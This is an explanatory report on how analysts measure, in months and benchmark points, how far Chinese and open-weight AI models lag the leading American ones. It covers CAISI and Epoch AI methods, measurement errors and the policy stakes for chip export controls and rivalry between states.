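# How far behind are following AI developers? Measured lags between countries and what they mean for rivalry between states

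## What a lag between AI developers is, and why states want to measure it

A lag between AI developers is the time one developer takes to match what another has already achieved. Researchers usually give it in months and compare countries, for example by estimating how long Chinese companies take to reach the level of the best American systems. Government testers, research groups and newspapers all publish such figures, which often differ.

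Estimates of a lag can differ by months depending on which test results are used. In May 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated V4 Pro, a recently released model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated up to then. CAISI's tests put it about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. CAISI also looked at DeepSeek's own published results, in which V4 Pro was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

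The two-month lag is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical paper on the model, gives a longer estimate of three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. These estimates and the eight-month figure differ because the testers used different tests and comparison models, not because anyone miscalculated. Deciding which to trust therefore requires looking at how each was produced.

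### The basic terms

A *model* is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer trains the model by repeatedly adjusting these numbers while the program works through data. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

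*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that this process takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 10^25 for V4 Pro, excluding the later stages of training. Most leading developers do not publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5 but labels the estimate speculative.

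The *frontier* is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. Outsiders can normally test only released models, so most published lags refer to the *public frontier*, the highest capability among those models. The *leader* is the developer or country that reaches a level of capability first, and a *follower* is one that reaches it later. By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States.

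Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight* model and run it on their own machines. A *closed* model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and outsiders can only send it requests. For example, for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covered a newer Chinese model, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models from a public website and ran them on its own cloud servers, but it had to reach the OpenAI and Anthropic models through online services. Most of the strong Chinese models of recent years are open-weight and most of the strong American ones are closed, so people often treat "China against the US" and "open against closed" as one comparison, even though the two lags can differ.

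A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In PortBench, one of CAISI's benchmarks, a model must rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language and is scored on how many hidden test cases the new version passes. PortBench is *held-out*, meaning that CAISI keeps the tasks private so that no developer can train a model on them. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the May comparison, scored 78% on PortBench, and V4 Pro scored 44%. Both scored 96% on a set of competition mathematics problems, so a reader who saw only that result would conclude that there was no gap.

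*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. Developers routinely do this with their own models. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. Distilling a competitor's model is more contentious. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts say this is not the only explanation for the companies' progress.

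### Four things people call "the gap"

The *lag* is the number of months between the date the leader reached a given level of capability and the date the follower reached it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which makes the lag about six months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

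The *score gap*, by contrast, is the difference between the leader's and follower's scores on the same date, in points or per cent. In CAISI's May evaluation, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where each additional 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of success. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

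Newspapers tend to report the gap as a percentage, which does not show how many months behind a developer is. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reported an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) reported that the gap had fallen to around 3% by October, the lowest on record.

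A gap in points does not convert to months at a fixed rate, because the conversion depends on how fast the leader was improving. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points and four months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about eight points apart, but OpenAI released them roughly eight months apart. If the leader speeds up, the gap in points can grow while the lag in months shrinks. For example, a follower six points behind a leader that gains one point a month has a lag of six months. If the leader then speeds up to three points a month and the follower falls to nine points behind, the lag shrinks to three months.

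A third gap is in *computing power*, the stock of specialised chips on which companies train and run their models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Another Epoch AI estimate, listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, is that smuggled chips could make up about a third of China's total, which would raise the 5% to about 8%, still a small share. Other estimates are somewhat higher because they measure different things. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, based on customs data, counts chips by the country where they ended up, and gives China about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 and the US 72%.

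The fourth gap, and the hardest to measure, is in *use*, meaning how widely people and firms in each economy have taken up the technology. Revenue is a rough stand-in, and by that measure China is far behind. Its six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But revenue misses a good deal of use, because a firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers may pay the developer nothing. The US government's testers have treated use separately from capability since their first evaluation of DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* listed adoption alongside performance, cost and security as areas where DeepSeek lagged, but also noted that the company's products were contributing to a rapid rise in worldwide use of Chinese models.

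Two of these gaps have moved in opposite directions. China's share of computing power has been falling for years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put it at about 40% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers at the start of 2022 and about 15% in March 2025. The researchers were unsure about the earlier figure because they had little data for those years, but Epoch AI's count of chip owners also shows a declining share up to the end of 2025. Chinese manufacturing does not make up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as its American rival Nvidia. Over much the same period, the gap in test scores narrowed from Bloomberg Intelligence's 10% to 15% to just 6%. Claims that "the gap is widening" and that "the gap is closing" may therefore both be right, if one is about chips and the other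 about test scores.

Even headlines that give the lag in months need careful reading. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* repeated a figure from a Mozilla report. In November 2026, the same outlet published *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), which mentioned a lag of up to nine months. The first headline describes the current position of open-weight models, while the second is about what may happen to Chinese models in the future.

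### Why governments want the number

States want to measure the lag partly because, for a dangerous ability such as breaking into computer networks, the lag between closed and open-weight models is roughly the time that defenders have to prepare. The developer of a closed model controls its safeguards and can tighten them. Once a comparable open-weight model is out, anyone who runs it on their own machines can get around its safeguards, as CAISI pointed out in its assessment of GLM-5.2. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks this lag for cyber tasks. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), AISI found that recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on these tasks, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

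Governments have also been quick to assess new models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. British and American testers published joint results on July 23. One test in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The assessment gives no lag in months, but a government that wants to know how soon such an ability will be available for download may find the one success in ten more useful.

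The figures also matter for trade policy. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and supporters defend the restrictions partly by their effect on the gap. An analysis published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, and would help its developers close in on the leading American models. The claim is that narrowing one of the four gaps, in computing power, would narrow another, in model capability. Testing this requires measuring both. The policy also comes under pressure when the measured gap shrinks. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads after the Chinese releases of that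 summer.

Two governments that might negotiate over AI also have an interest in knowing who is ahead, and for how long. In September 2026, shortly before an expected meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump in Washington, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile".

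The length of a lead matters here because a state may judge a deal partly by how much its rival gains. Scholars of international relations distinguish between a state's *absolute gain*, which is what it gets from an agreement compared with having no agreement, and its *relative gain*, which is what it gets compared with what its partner gets. Suppose a deal is worth five units to one state and eight to its rival. The first state should sign if it considers only its absolute gain. But it would end up three units behind, and if it fears that the rival will one day use that advantage against it, it may refuse a deal that would have left both better off. A rival has more time to use an advantage in AI this way if it lasts for years rather than months, though whether short leads really calm this fear is disputed.

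Before a figure like eight months can support that kind of argument, researchers have to estimate the lag from test scores and release dates, using a method that others can repeat, and check for errors that make it too long or too short. They can then apply the same method to China and the other countries that are trying to catch up. The report next covers the causes of catching up, because any projection of the lag depends on whether those causes will last. It ends with what a lead of a given length is worth to the state that holds it, and how much its rivals should fear it.

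## How to calculate a lag in months from test scores

Research groups differ in the details, but to calculate a lag between two countries they all have to do roughly the following:

1. Choose the models. The analyst collects test results for the strongest models from each country and notes when each model came out. The same procedure works for open-weight and closed models.
2. Put the models on one scale. Few models have taken exactly the same tests, so the analyst needs a statistical method that turns the results into one ability score per model.
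3. Draw a best-so-far line for each country. On any date, the line stands at the highest score that any model from that country has reached. It stays flat until a developer sets a new record, then jumps. Weaker releases have no effect on it.
4. Match levels. The analyst takes the follower's score and looks for the point at which the leader's line passed it.
5. Read off the dates. The time between them is the lag.

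The last step requires choosing whether to count from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 16, 2025, so a lag counted from the announcement would be about four months longer. CAISI and Epoch AI both count from releases, but they differ in how they build the scale and in what they accept as a match.

### CAISI's scale

CAISI uses *item response theory* (IRT), a method from exam design. A student may get a question right because the student is good or because the question is easy, so IRT estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from all the right and wrong answers. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as a question. For its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May 2026, CAISI applied the method to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

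CAISI uses the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model. Each AI model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and to 95% if ability is three units higher. The chance depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary.

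The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. The method therefore assumes that a stronger model has the same advantage in odds on every task, easy or hard, which allows a single number to describe how far apart two models are.

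CAISI then stretches the scale so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten, a convention from chess Elo ratings. One unit of θ becomes about 174 points, and a 200-point increase roughly triples the odds.

GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and V4 Pro scores 800, a gap of 460 points. Since 10^(460/400) is about 14, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 should succeed 61% of the time on a hard task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, and 99% of the time on an easy task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points at 95% confidence. If the two errors are independent, the true odds ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

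Benchmark results can show a much smaller gap than this factor of 14. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, GPT-5.5 scored 81% and V4 Pro 74%, an odds ratio of only 1.5. One reason is that the factor of 14 applies to a single task, while a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty. If half the tasks in a test were so easy that both models solved them and half were so hard that neither did, both models would score 50%, even if their odds on every task differed by a factor of 14. Another reason is that the gap between two models is wider in some fields than in others, and a single ability score averages over them.

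The average depends on the weights. SWE-Bench Verified has 489 problems, while the three mathematics benchmarks have between 30 and 58 each. If every task counted equally, software would count much more than mathematics. CAISI therefore gives equal weight to each of five fields (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a field. This weighting is reasonable, but someone who cares mainly about cyber attacks would choose different weights and might get a different lag.

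To convert scores to months, CAISI first picks out each country's frontier models, meaning those with higher ability than any earlier model from the same country. It then fits a straight line through each country's frontier models. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI started the lines at OpenAI's o1, the first frontier *reasoning model*, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. It also drew a band around each line to show which other straight lines would fit the data about as well. From the lines in the May evaluation, CAISI concluded that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months. It also found that the American model closest in ability to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier.

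### Epoch AI's index

CAISI runs its own tests on a few dozen models. Epoch AI wanted a longer record, so it combines its own tests with results from independent leaderboards and developers' reports. No single test covers the whole period, because the best models soon score close to 100% and the test can no longer separate them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, explains this problem and sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

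The method links benchmarks through models that have been tested on more than one of them. Suppose an old model scored 60% on an old benchmark and a new model scored 40% on a new one. These scores aren't directly comparable. But if a third model scored 90% on the old benchmark and 20% on the new one, it is probably better than the old model and worse than the new model. With enough overlaps, the method can estimate how far apart all the models are and how hard each benchmark is. The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

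Where CAISI estimates the difficulty of each task, Epoch AI works with a model's total score on each benchmark. It fits a logistic curve for every benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−s(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the benchmark's slope. CAISI's formula has no equivalent of s. On a steep benchmark, scores rise from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. A shallow benchmark separates models over a wider range, but less sharply.

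Real scores scatter around these curves. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the scatter with a beta distribution, which keeps every score between 0 and 100% and makes the scatter widest when the expected score is 50%. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that difficulty, slope and noise together determine how precisely one test result places a model on the scale. A result of 98%, for example, is compatible with a wide range of capabilities. Epoch AI only scores models with results from at least four benchmarks.

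The units are arbitrary here too. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to these two. As a rough guide to the size of a point, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that when the index was new, a gain of five points went with about a doubling of the "time horizon", the research group METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete.

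A point on the ECI is much larger than a point on CAISI's scale. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro are 460 points apart on CAISI's scale and about nine apart on the ECI. But both methods put V4 Pro at about the level of GPT-5. CAISI matched the two models, and in the September 2026 edition of the ECI, V4 Pro scores 149.2, less than a point below GPT-5.

### Epoch AI's matching rule

Epoch AI calculates the lag between the United States and China separately for every day. It takes the score of the best Chinese model available on that day, finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better, and counts the time between the two days. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. In symbols, if C(t) is the best Chinese score up to day t and U(s) is the best American score up to day s:

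lag on day t = t − (the last day s on which U(s) ≤ C(t) + 1)

Because the American line is flat between records, this last day is always the eve of a record that the Chinese model cannot match.

The lag calculated this way has a sawtooth shape, as the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 show. In mid-July 2026, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, with 153.6 points. The first American model to beat that by more than a point was GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.1 and came out on December 11, 2025. On July 15 the lag was therefore 7.1 months. It had been growing by one day every day because neither the best Chinese score nor the date on which the Americans had passed it had changed.

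On July 16, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, well above GPT-5.2 Pro. The earliest American model that outscored Kimi K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6 and was released on March 5, 2026, so the lag fell from 7.1 months to 4.4. No Chinese developer had beaten Kimi K3 by September 1, so the lag had grown to 5.9 months by then. The score gap stayed at about five points during those six weeks because neither country set a new record.

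The peak of 7.1 months is the time Chinese developers took to match GPT-5.2 Pro. The low of 4.4 months is the time since the release of the next American model they had not yet matched. Both are correct, but a journalist who calculates the lag on the day of a big Chinese release will always get a low point. Averaging the lag over many days avoids this.

Epoch AI applied this rule to data from 2023 to December 2025 and found an average lag of seven months for China. It left out the first model on each side, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B from the Chinese company Baichuan, because neither was likely at the true frontier. The longest lag was 14 months, from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first reached its level.

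Epoch AI has also published two average lags for open-weight models, using different methods. In October 2025, it reported a lag of three months for the period since January 2023 (3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3). This estimate averaged over score levels, measuring how much later open-weight models reached each level that both sides had reached. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) instead averaged the lag over days, from January 1 to May 28, 2026.

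Both estimates count an open-weight model as having caught up once the difference between its score and the closed model's is no longer statistically significant, instead of using the one-point tolerance from the comparison with China. To test this, Edwards and Emberson repeatedly drew new samples from the benchmark scores, recalculated the index for each sample, and compared the open-weight model with earlier closed ones. If the open-weight model beat a closed model in at least 5% of the samples, they counted it as having caught up. This standard is generous. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the average lag rose from four months to six. Since the methods differ and four months lies well inside the October interval, the difference between the two estimates' averages is weak evidence that open-weight models have fallen further behind.

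### How long it took a Chinese model to match o3

The effect of these choices is clear in the case of o3. OpenAI released the model in April 2025, and by the end of that year several Chinese models were close to it. Which of them caught up first differs across three editions of the index.

| Edition of the ECI | o3 (April 16, 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 6, 2025) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 1, 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (January 27, 2026) | First Chinese model within one point |
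|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 146.8 | 145.1 | 144.6 | not yet out | none |
| May 2026 | 147.3 | 145.6 | 146.5 | 148.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2, after 7.5 months |
| September 2026 | 147.1 | 146.1 | 146.5 | 148.2 | Kimi K2 Thinking, after 6.7 months |

In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 was more than two points short of o3, so Epoch AI reported that no Chinese model had caught up. By May, the same model was within a point. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 was the first Chinese model to score higher than o3, a little over nine months after o3's release. In the September edition, Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, also came within a point, which moved the date when a Chinese model matched o3 back to November.

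DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose 1.9 points between December and May, almost twice the tolerance, even though the model had not changed. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new models and new test results can shift the scores of old ones. The match in September is also only just within the tolerance, with Kimi K2 Thinking 0.95 points behind o3. If it were another tenth of a point behind, the first match would again be DeepSeek-V3.2, almost a month later.

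The tolerance is also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. In the September edition, the 90% interval is 145.3 to 148.5 for o3 and 143.6 to 147.5 for Kimi K2 Thinking, so we can't tell from these scores which model is better. Under a more generous rule, the match might come even earlier. Alibaba released a reasoning version of its Qwen3 model in July 2025, just over three months after o3. That version's central score is 144.8, but its interval extends to 147.6, above o3's central score, so a test like the one Edwards and Emberson used could well count it as level with o3.

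China's lag behind o3 could therefore be anywhere from about three to about nine months, depending on how much evidence we require that a Chinese model has matched it. A published lag means little unless readers know the rule used to decide a match and the edition of the scores used. These choices alone may explain a difference of one or two months between two estimates.

Score gaps published in different editions also can't be compared directly. In October 2025, Epoch AI likened an average gap of seven points to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In the September 2026 edition, those two models are three points apart. To see whether a gap has grown, readers should therefore recalculate the old gap with the new scores.

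### Converting points to months

A quicker way to estimate a lag is to divide the score gap by the rate at which the top scores are rising. Epoch AI's September 2026 edition includes a straight line through the record-setting models since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The line rises by 14 points a year. At that rate, the eight-point gap between open-weight and closed models corresponds to 8/14 of a year, or about seven months. But Edwards and Emberson, who measured the eight-point gap, found a lag of only four months by matching dates.

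Most of the difference comes from the matching rule. The division counts the full eight-point gap, while the statistical test can treat an open-weight model as level when it is still somewhat behind. Under the stricter rule, the lag was six months, which leaves only one month to explain. Uncertainty in the gap could account for that month by itself, because the 90% interval of seven to 11 points converts to a lag of six to more than nine months.

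The speed is uncertain too, because the frontier does not advance evenly. In the September edition, it rose by 0.3 points in the two months after GPT-5's release and then by 2.8 points in the following six weeks. Before reasoning models, the trend was six points a year, which would make an eight-point gap a lag of 16 months. The calculation should use the leader's speed when it passed through the scores in question, which may not be its speed today.

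Dividing can also give the same lag as matching dates, or a shorter one. On the day Kimi K3 came out, it was 5.15 points behind the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Dividing that gap by 14 points a year gives a lag of 4.4 months, the same as matching dates. By September 1, the score gap had not changed, so dividing still gave 4.4 months, but the lag from matching dates had grown to 5.9 months.

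Matching dates is usually better for describing the past, because it needs no assumption about the speed of progress. Dividing is more useful when the follower's score falls in a wide gap between the scores of two of the leader's models. Suppose the leader jumps from 150 to 156 points in a single release and the follower then reaches 154. With a one-point tolerance, date matching counts the follower as having matched only the older model and ignores the four points by which it exceeds that model. Dividing by the trend rate would count those points as more than three months of progress.

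## Errors that make a lag look shorter or longer

A correctly calculated lag can still be wrong if the test scores favour one side or the release dates don't accurately show when each developer had a given capability. These errors can be as large as the lag itself. For DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a different choice of tests changed the estimated lag from two months to eight.

### Tests that the developer chose

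A company chooses which of its model's results to publish, and it has good reason to prefer tests on which the model does well. A lag calculated from those results is therefore usually too short.

A developer's choice of tests can make a lag look shorter. Moonshot AI published 35 results for Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then one week old, on 19. But as scaling01 noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), 24 of the 35 tests involved either images or agent work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out with software tools). None covered cyber attacks, biology or long documents, and hardly any involved serious mathematics. When Epoch AI ran FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

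Independent testers' choices about what to test also affect the measured lag. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an index that gives agent tasks and short coding problems 58% of the weight. Using that index, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind. The same calculation gave four to five months on the ECI, which covers a broader range of tests.

The best check is whether the tester finalized the list of tests before seeing any results. If only the developer's own results exist, the reader can at least look for missing fields.

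### Contaminated and saturated tests

Developers train their models on text from the web, where public tests end up, so a model may have seen the questions and answers before it takes the test. Researchers call this *contamination*, and it means the score partly measures memory. The measured lag is too short if the follower's model has seen more of the test than the leader's, and too long if the leader's has seen more. Both American and Chinese companies have been suspected of this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that critics accused Meta of tuning special versions of its Llama 4 model for a leaderboard and perhaps training on test questions, which Meta disputed.

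Held-out tests are the usual remedy, but it is easy to read too much into their results. V4 Pro was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 34 points behind on the held-out PortBench. The simpler explanation for the wider gap is that PortBench is harder and better separates the best models from the next tier, not that DeepSeek trained on the public problems. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 73% and 41% on the two tests in CAISI's evaluation, almost the same as V4 Pro's 74% and 44%. Training on the public problems would explain this similarity only if both companies' models had seen those problems to the same extent.

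A new edition of an annual exam is another check, because a model that finished training before the exam took place can't have memorised it. If the model's score drops much more than other models' scores between the old edition and the new one, and human contestants didn't also find the new exam harder, the old score was probably inflated.

A test is *saturated* when every strong model gets nearly everything right. Including a saturated test in an average makes the follower look closer than it is. In CAISI's July assessment, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3% on three mathematics tests and Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 97.4%, but they scored 42% and 80% on PortBench. The mathematics tests are also short. On one of them, V4 Pro's 97% and GPT-5.5's 100% differ by a single problem.

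Mistakes in the tests lower the ceiling further. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a model that gets everything right will score 97%, and a higher score may be a sign that a model has memorised the answer key. A reader can deal with saturation by setting aside any test on which the leader scores above 90% and measuring the gap on the rest.

### The dispute over V4 Pro

On some of CAISI's tests, V4 Pro does match Claude Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek's own results suggested. On others it falls well short.

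| Test | Access | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | public | 32%, partly estimated | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | held-out | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | held-out | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
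| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | public | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the first three tests. On the last six, it was ahead on four tests and at most five points behind on the other two. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the first three tests are sound.

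Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object to all three tests. CAISI ran only part of the cyber test on V4 Pro and estimated the rest statistically. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI did not score ARC-AGI-2 the same way as the public leaderboard.

The objection to the cyber test has some merit. CAISI made its estimate by applying item response theory to 35 models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI testing usually involves far fewer test takers and far more questions than the human exams for which statisticians developed the standard tools. Still, CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro would have to be 14 points too low for the model to match Opus 4.6. British testers also found V4 Pro weaker than Opus 4.6. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it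 did about as well on short cyber tasks as Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6.

CAISI keeps PortBench private so that it stays out of training data, which means nobody outside CAISI can confirm that the test is fair. But the ARC Prize Foundation, not the US government, created the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and the gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 is almost the same on both tests. ARC-AGI-2's unusual scoring matters less because CAISI applied it to every model it compared.

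A broader objection is that CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, belongs to one of the two countries it is comparing. The administration directed it to study Chinese models in its AI Action Plan. CAISI also may not be free to publish its findings. In August 2026, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary about reports that the White House had ousted two CAISI leaders within months and that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments. These Democrats belong to the opposition party, and they did not question the V4 Pro scores. But if officials can block assessments, the published ones may be a biased selection even if each is accurate.

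CAISI's published method addresses part of this problem. CAISI committed to its tests before it had the results. It ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty installation is unlikely. Seven of the nine tests are public, and anyone with enough hardware can download the model and repeat them. The method can't show that the choice of tests was fair, because a tester could commit in advance to tests it expects to favour its own side.

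CAISI's cost comparison is weaker. It compared V4 Pro with only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, after ruling out models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the test. Ruling out expensive models removed the ones against which V4 Pro would have looked cheapest. On tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. This weakness doesn't affect CAISI's eight-month figure, which doesn't take cost into account.

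Eight months is a better estimate of V4 Pro's lag than two, because the ECI, which uses a different mix of tests, also puts the model close to GPT-5. But eight months was probably too long for China as a whole. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released the same month as V4 Pro, was 1.6 points above GPT-5. The first American model to beat Kimi K2.6 by more than a point was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months before it. That fits the range of three to seven months that Brand and Lambert read from the same index for the period since early 2025. They disagree about how to interpret it, and Brand thinks the best open models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert does.

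### Poor set-ups and unequal budgets

Other errors make the follower look further behind. A model's score depends partly on the instructions and software that the tester gives it, and a tester may know the leader's models better. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests in its July assessment, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without that prompt. UK AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models it tested and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

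Brand and Lambert make a related complaint about how CAISI and Epoch AI test coding. Both give a model a command line and a fixed number of tokens, while developers train their models to work inside richer programs such as Claude Code. The plain set-up probably lowers the scores of American as well as Chinese models, so it makes the lag look too long only if Chinese models lose more from it. Brand and Lambert give no evidence that they do.

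CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off, because a model that refuses a cyber task would otherwise look incapable of it. That is the right choice for measuring ability, but ordinary customers get the models with the safeguards on, so for them the practical lag on such tasks is shorter than the measured one.

Testers sometimes can't run all their tests. TechInformed reports that British and American testers ran only some of their evaluations on Kimi K3 because of how they had to access it, and that their overall estimate of its cyber capabilities relied on a single benchmark. Such an estimate could be too high or too low.

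The number of tokens a model is allowed to use can matter even more than the set-up. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reran the cyber tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, this time with a limit of 10 million tokens. The length of task that the model could complete half the time, measured by how long human experts need, rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The paper also estimates that this length doubles every 5.7 months among recent models. At that rate, the increase equals about ten months of progress, although some of it came from giving the model a second attempt. A tester who gave only the leader the higher limit could therefore make a typical lag look more than twice as long.

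Giving every model the same token limit largely solves this. CAISI caps every model at a million tokens per task on PortBench and the cyber test, with input tokens counting for less than output tokens. To check whether the size of the limit mattered, UK AISI raised it from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

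### Cheap models and repeated attempts

Comparing models at equal token limits leaves out differences in price. At UK AISI's prices, a user could run V4 Pro about 45 times for the cost of one Opus 4.5 solution. If repeated attempts made up for V4 Pro's lower ability, a comparison at equal cost would show a much shorter lag.

A LessWrong post, *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, argues that they often do. If a model has a chance p of solving a task, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

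1 − (1 − p)^n

A model with a 30% chance of success on one attempt would have a 51% chance with two attempts and 76% with four. The author applied this calculation to METR's estimates and concluded that in most comparisons, two runs of a cheap Chinese model would match the leading American one.

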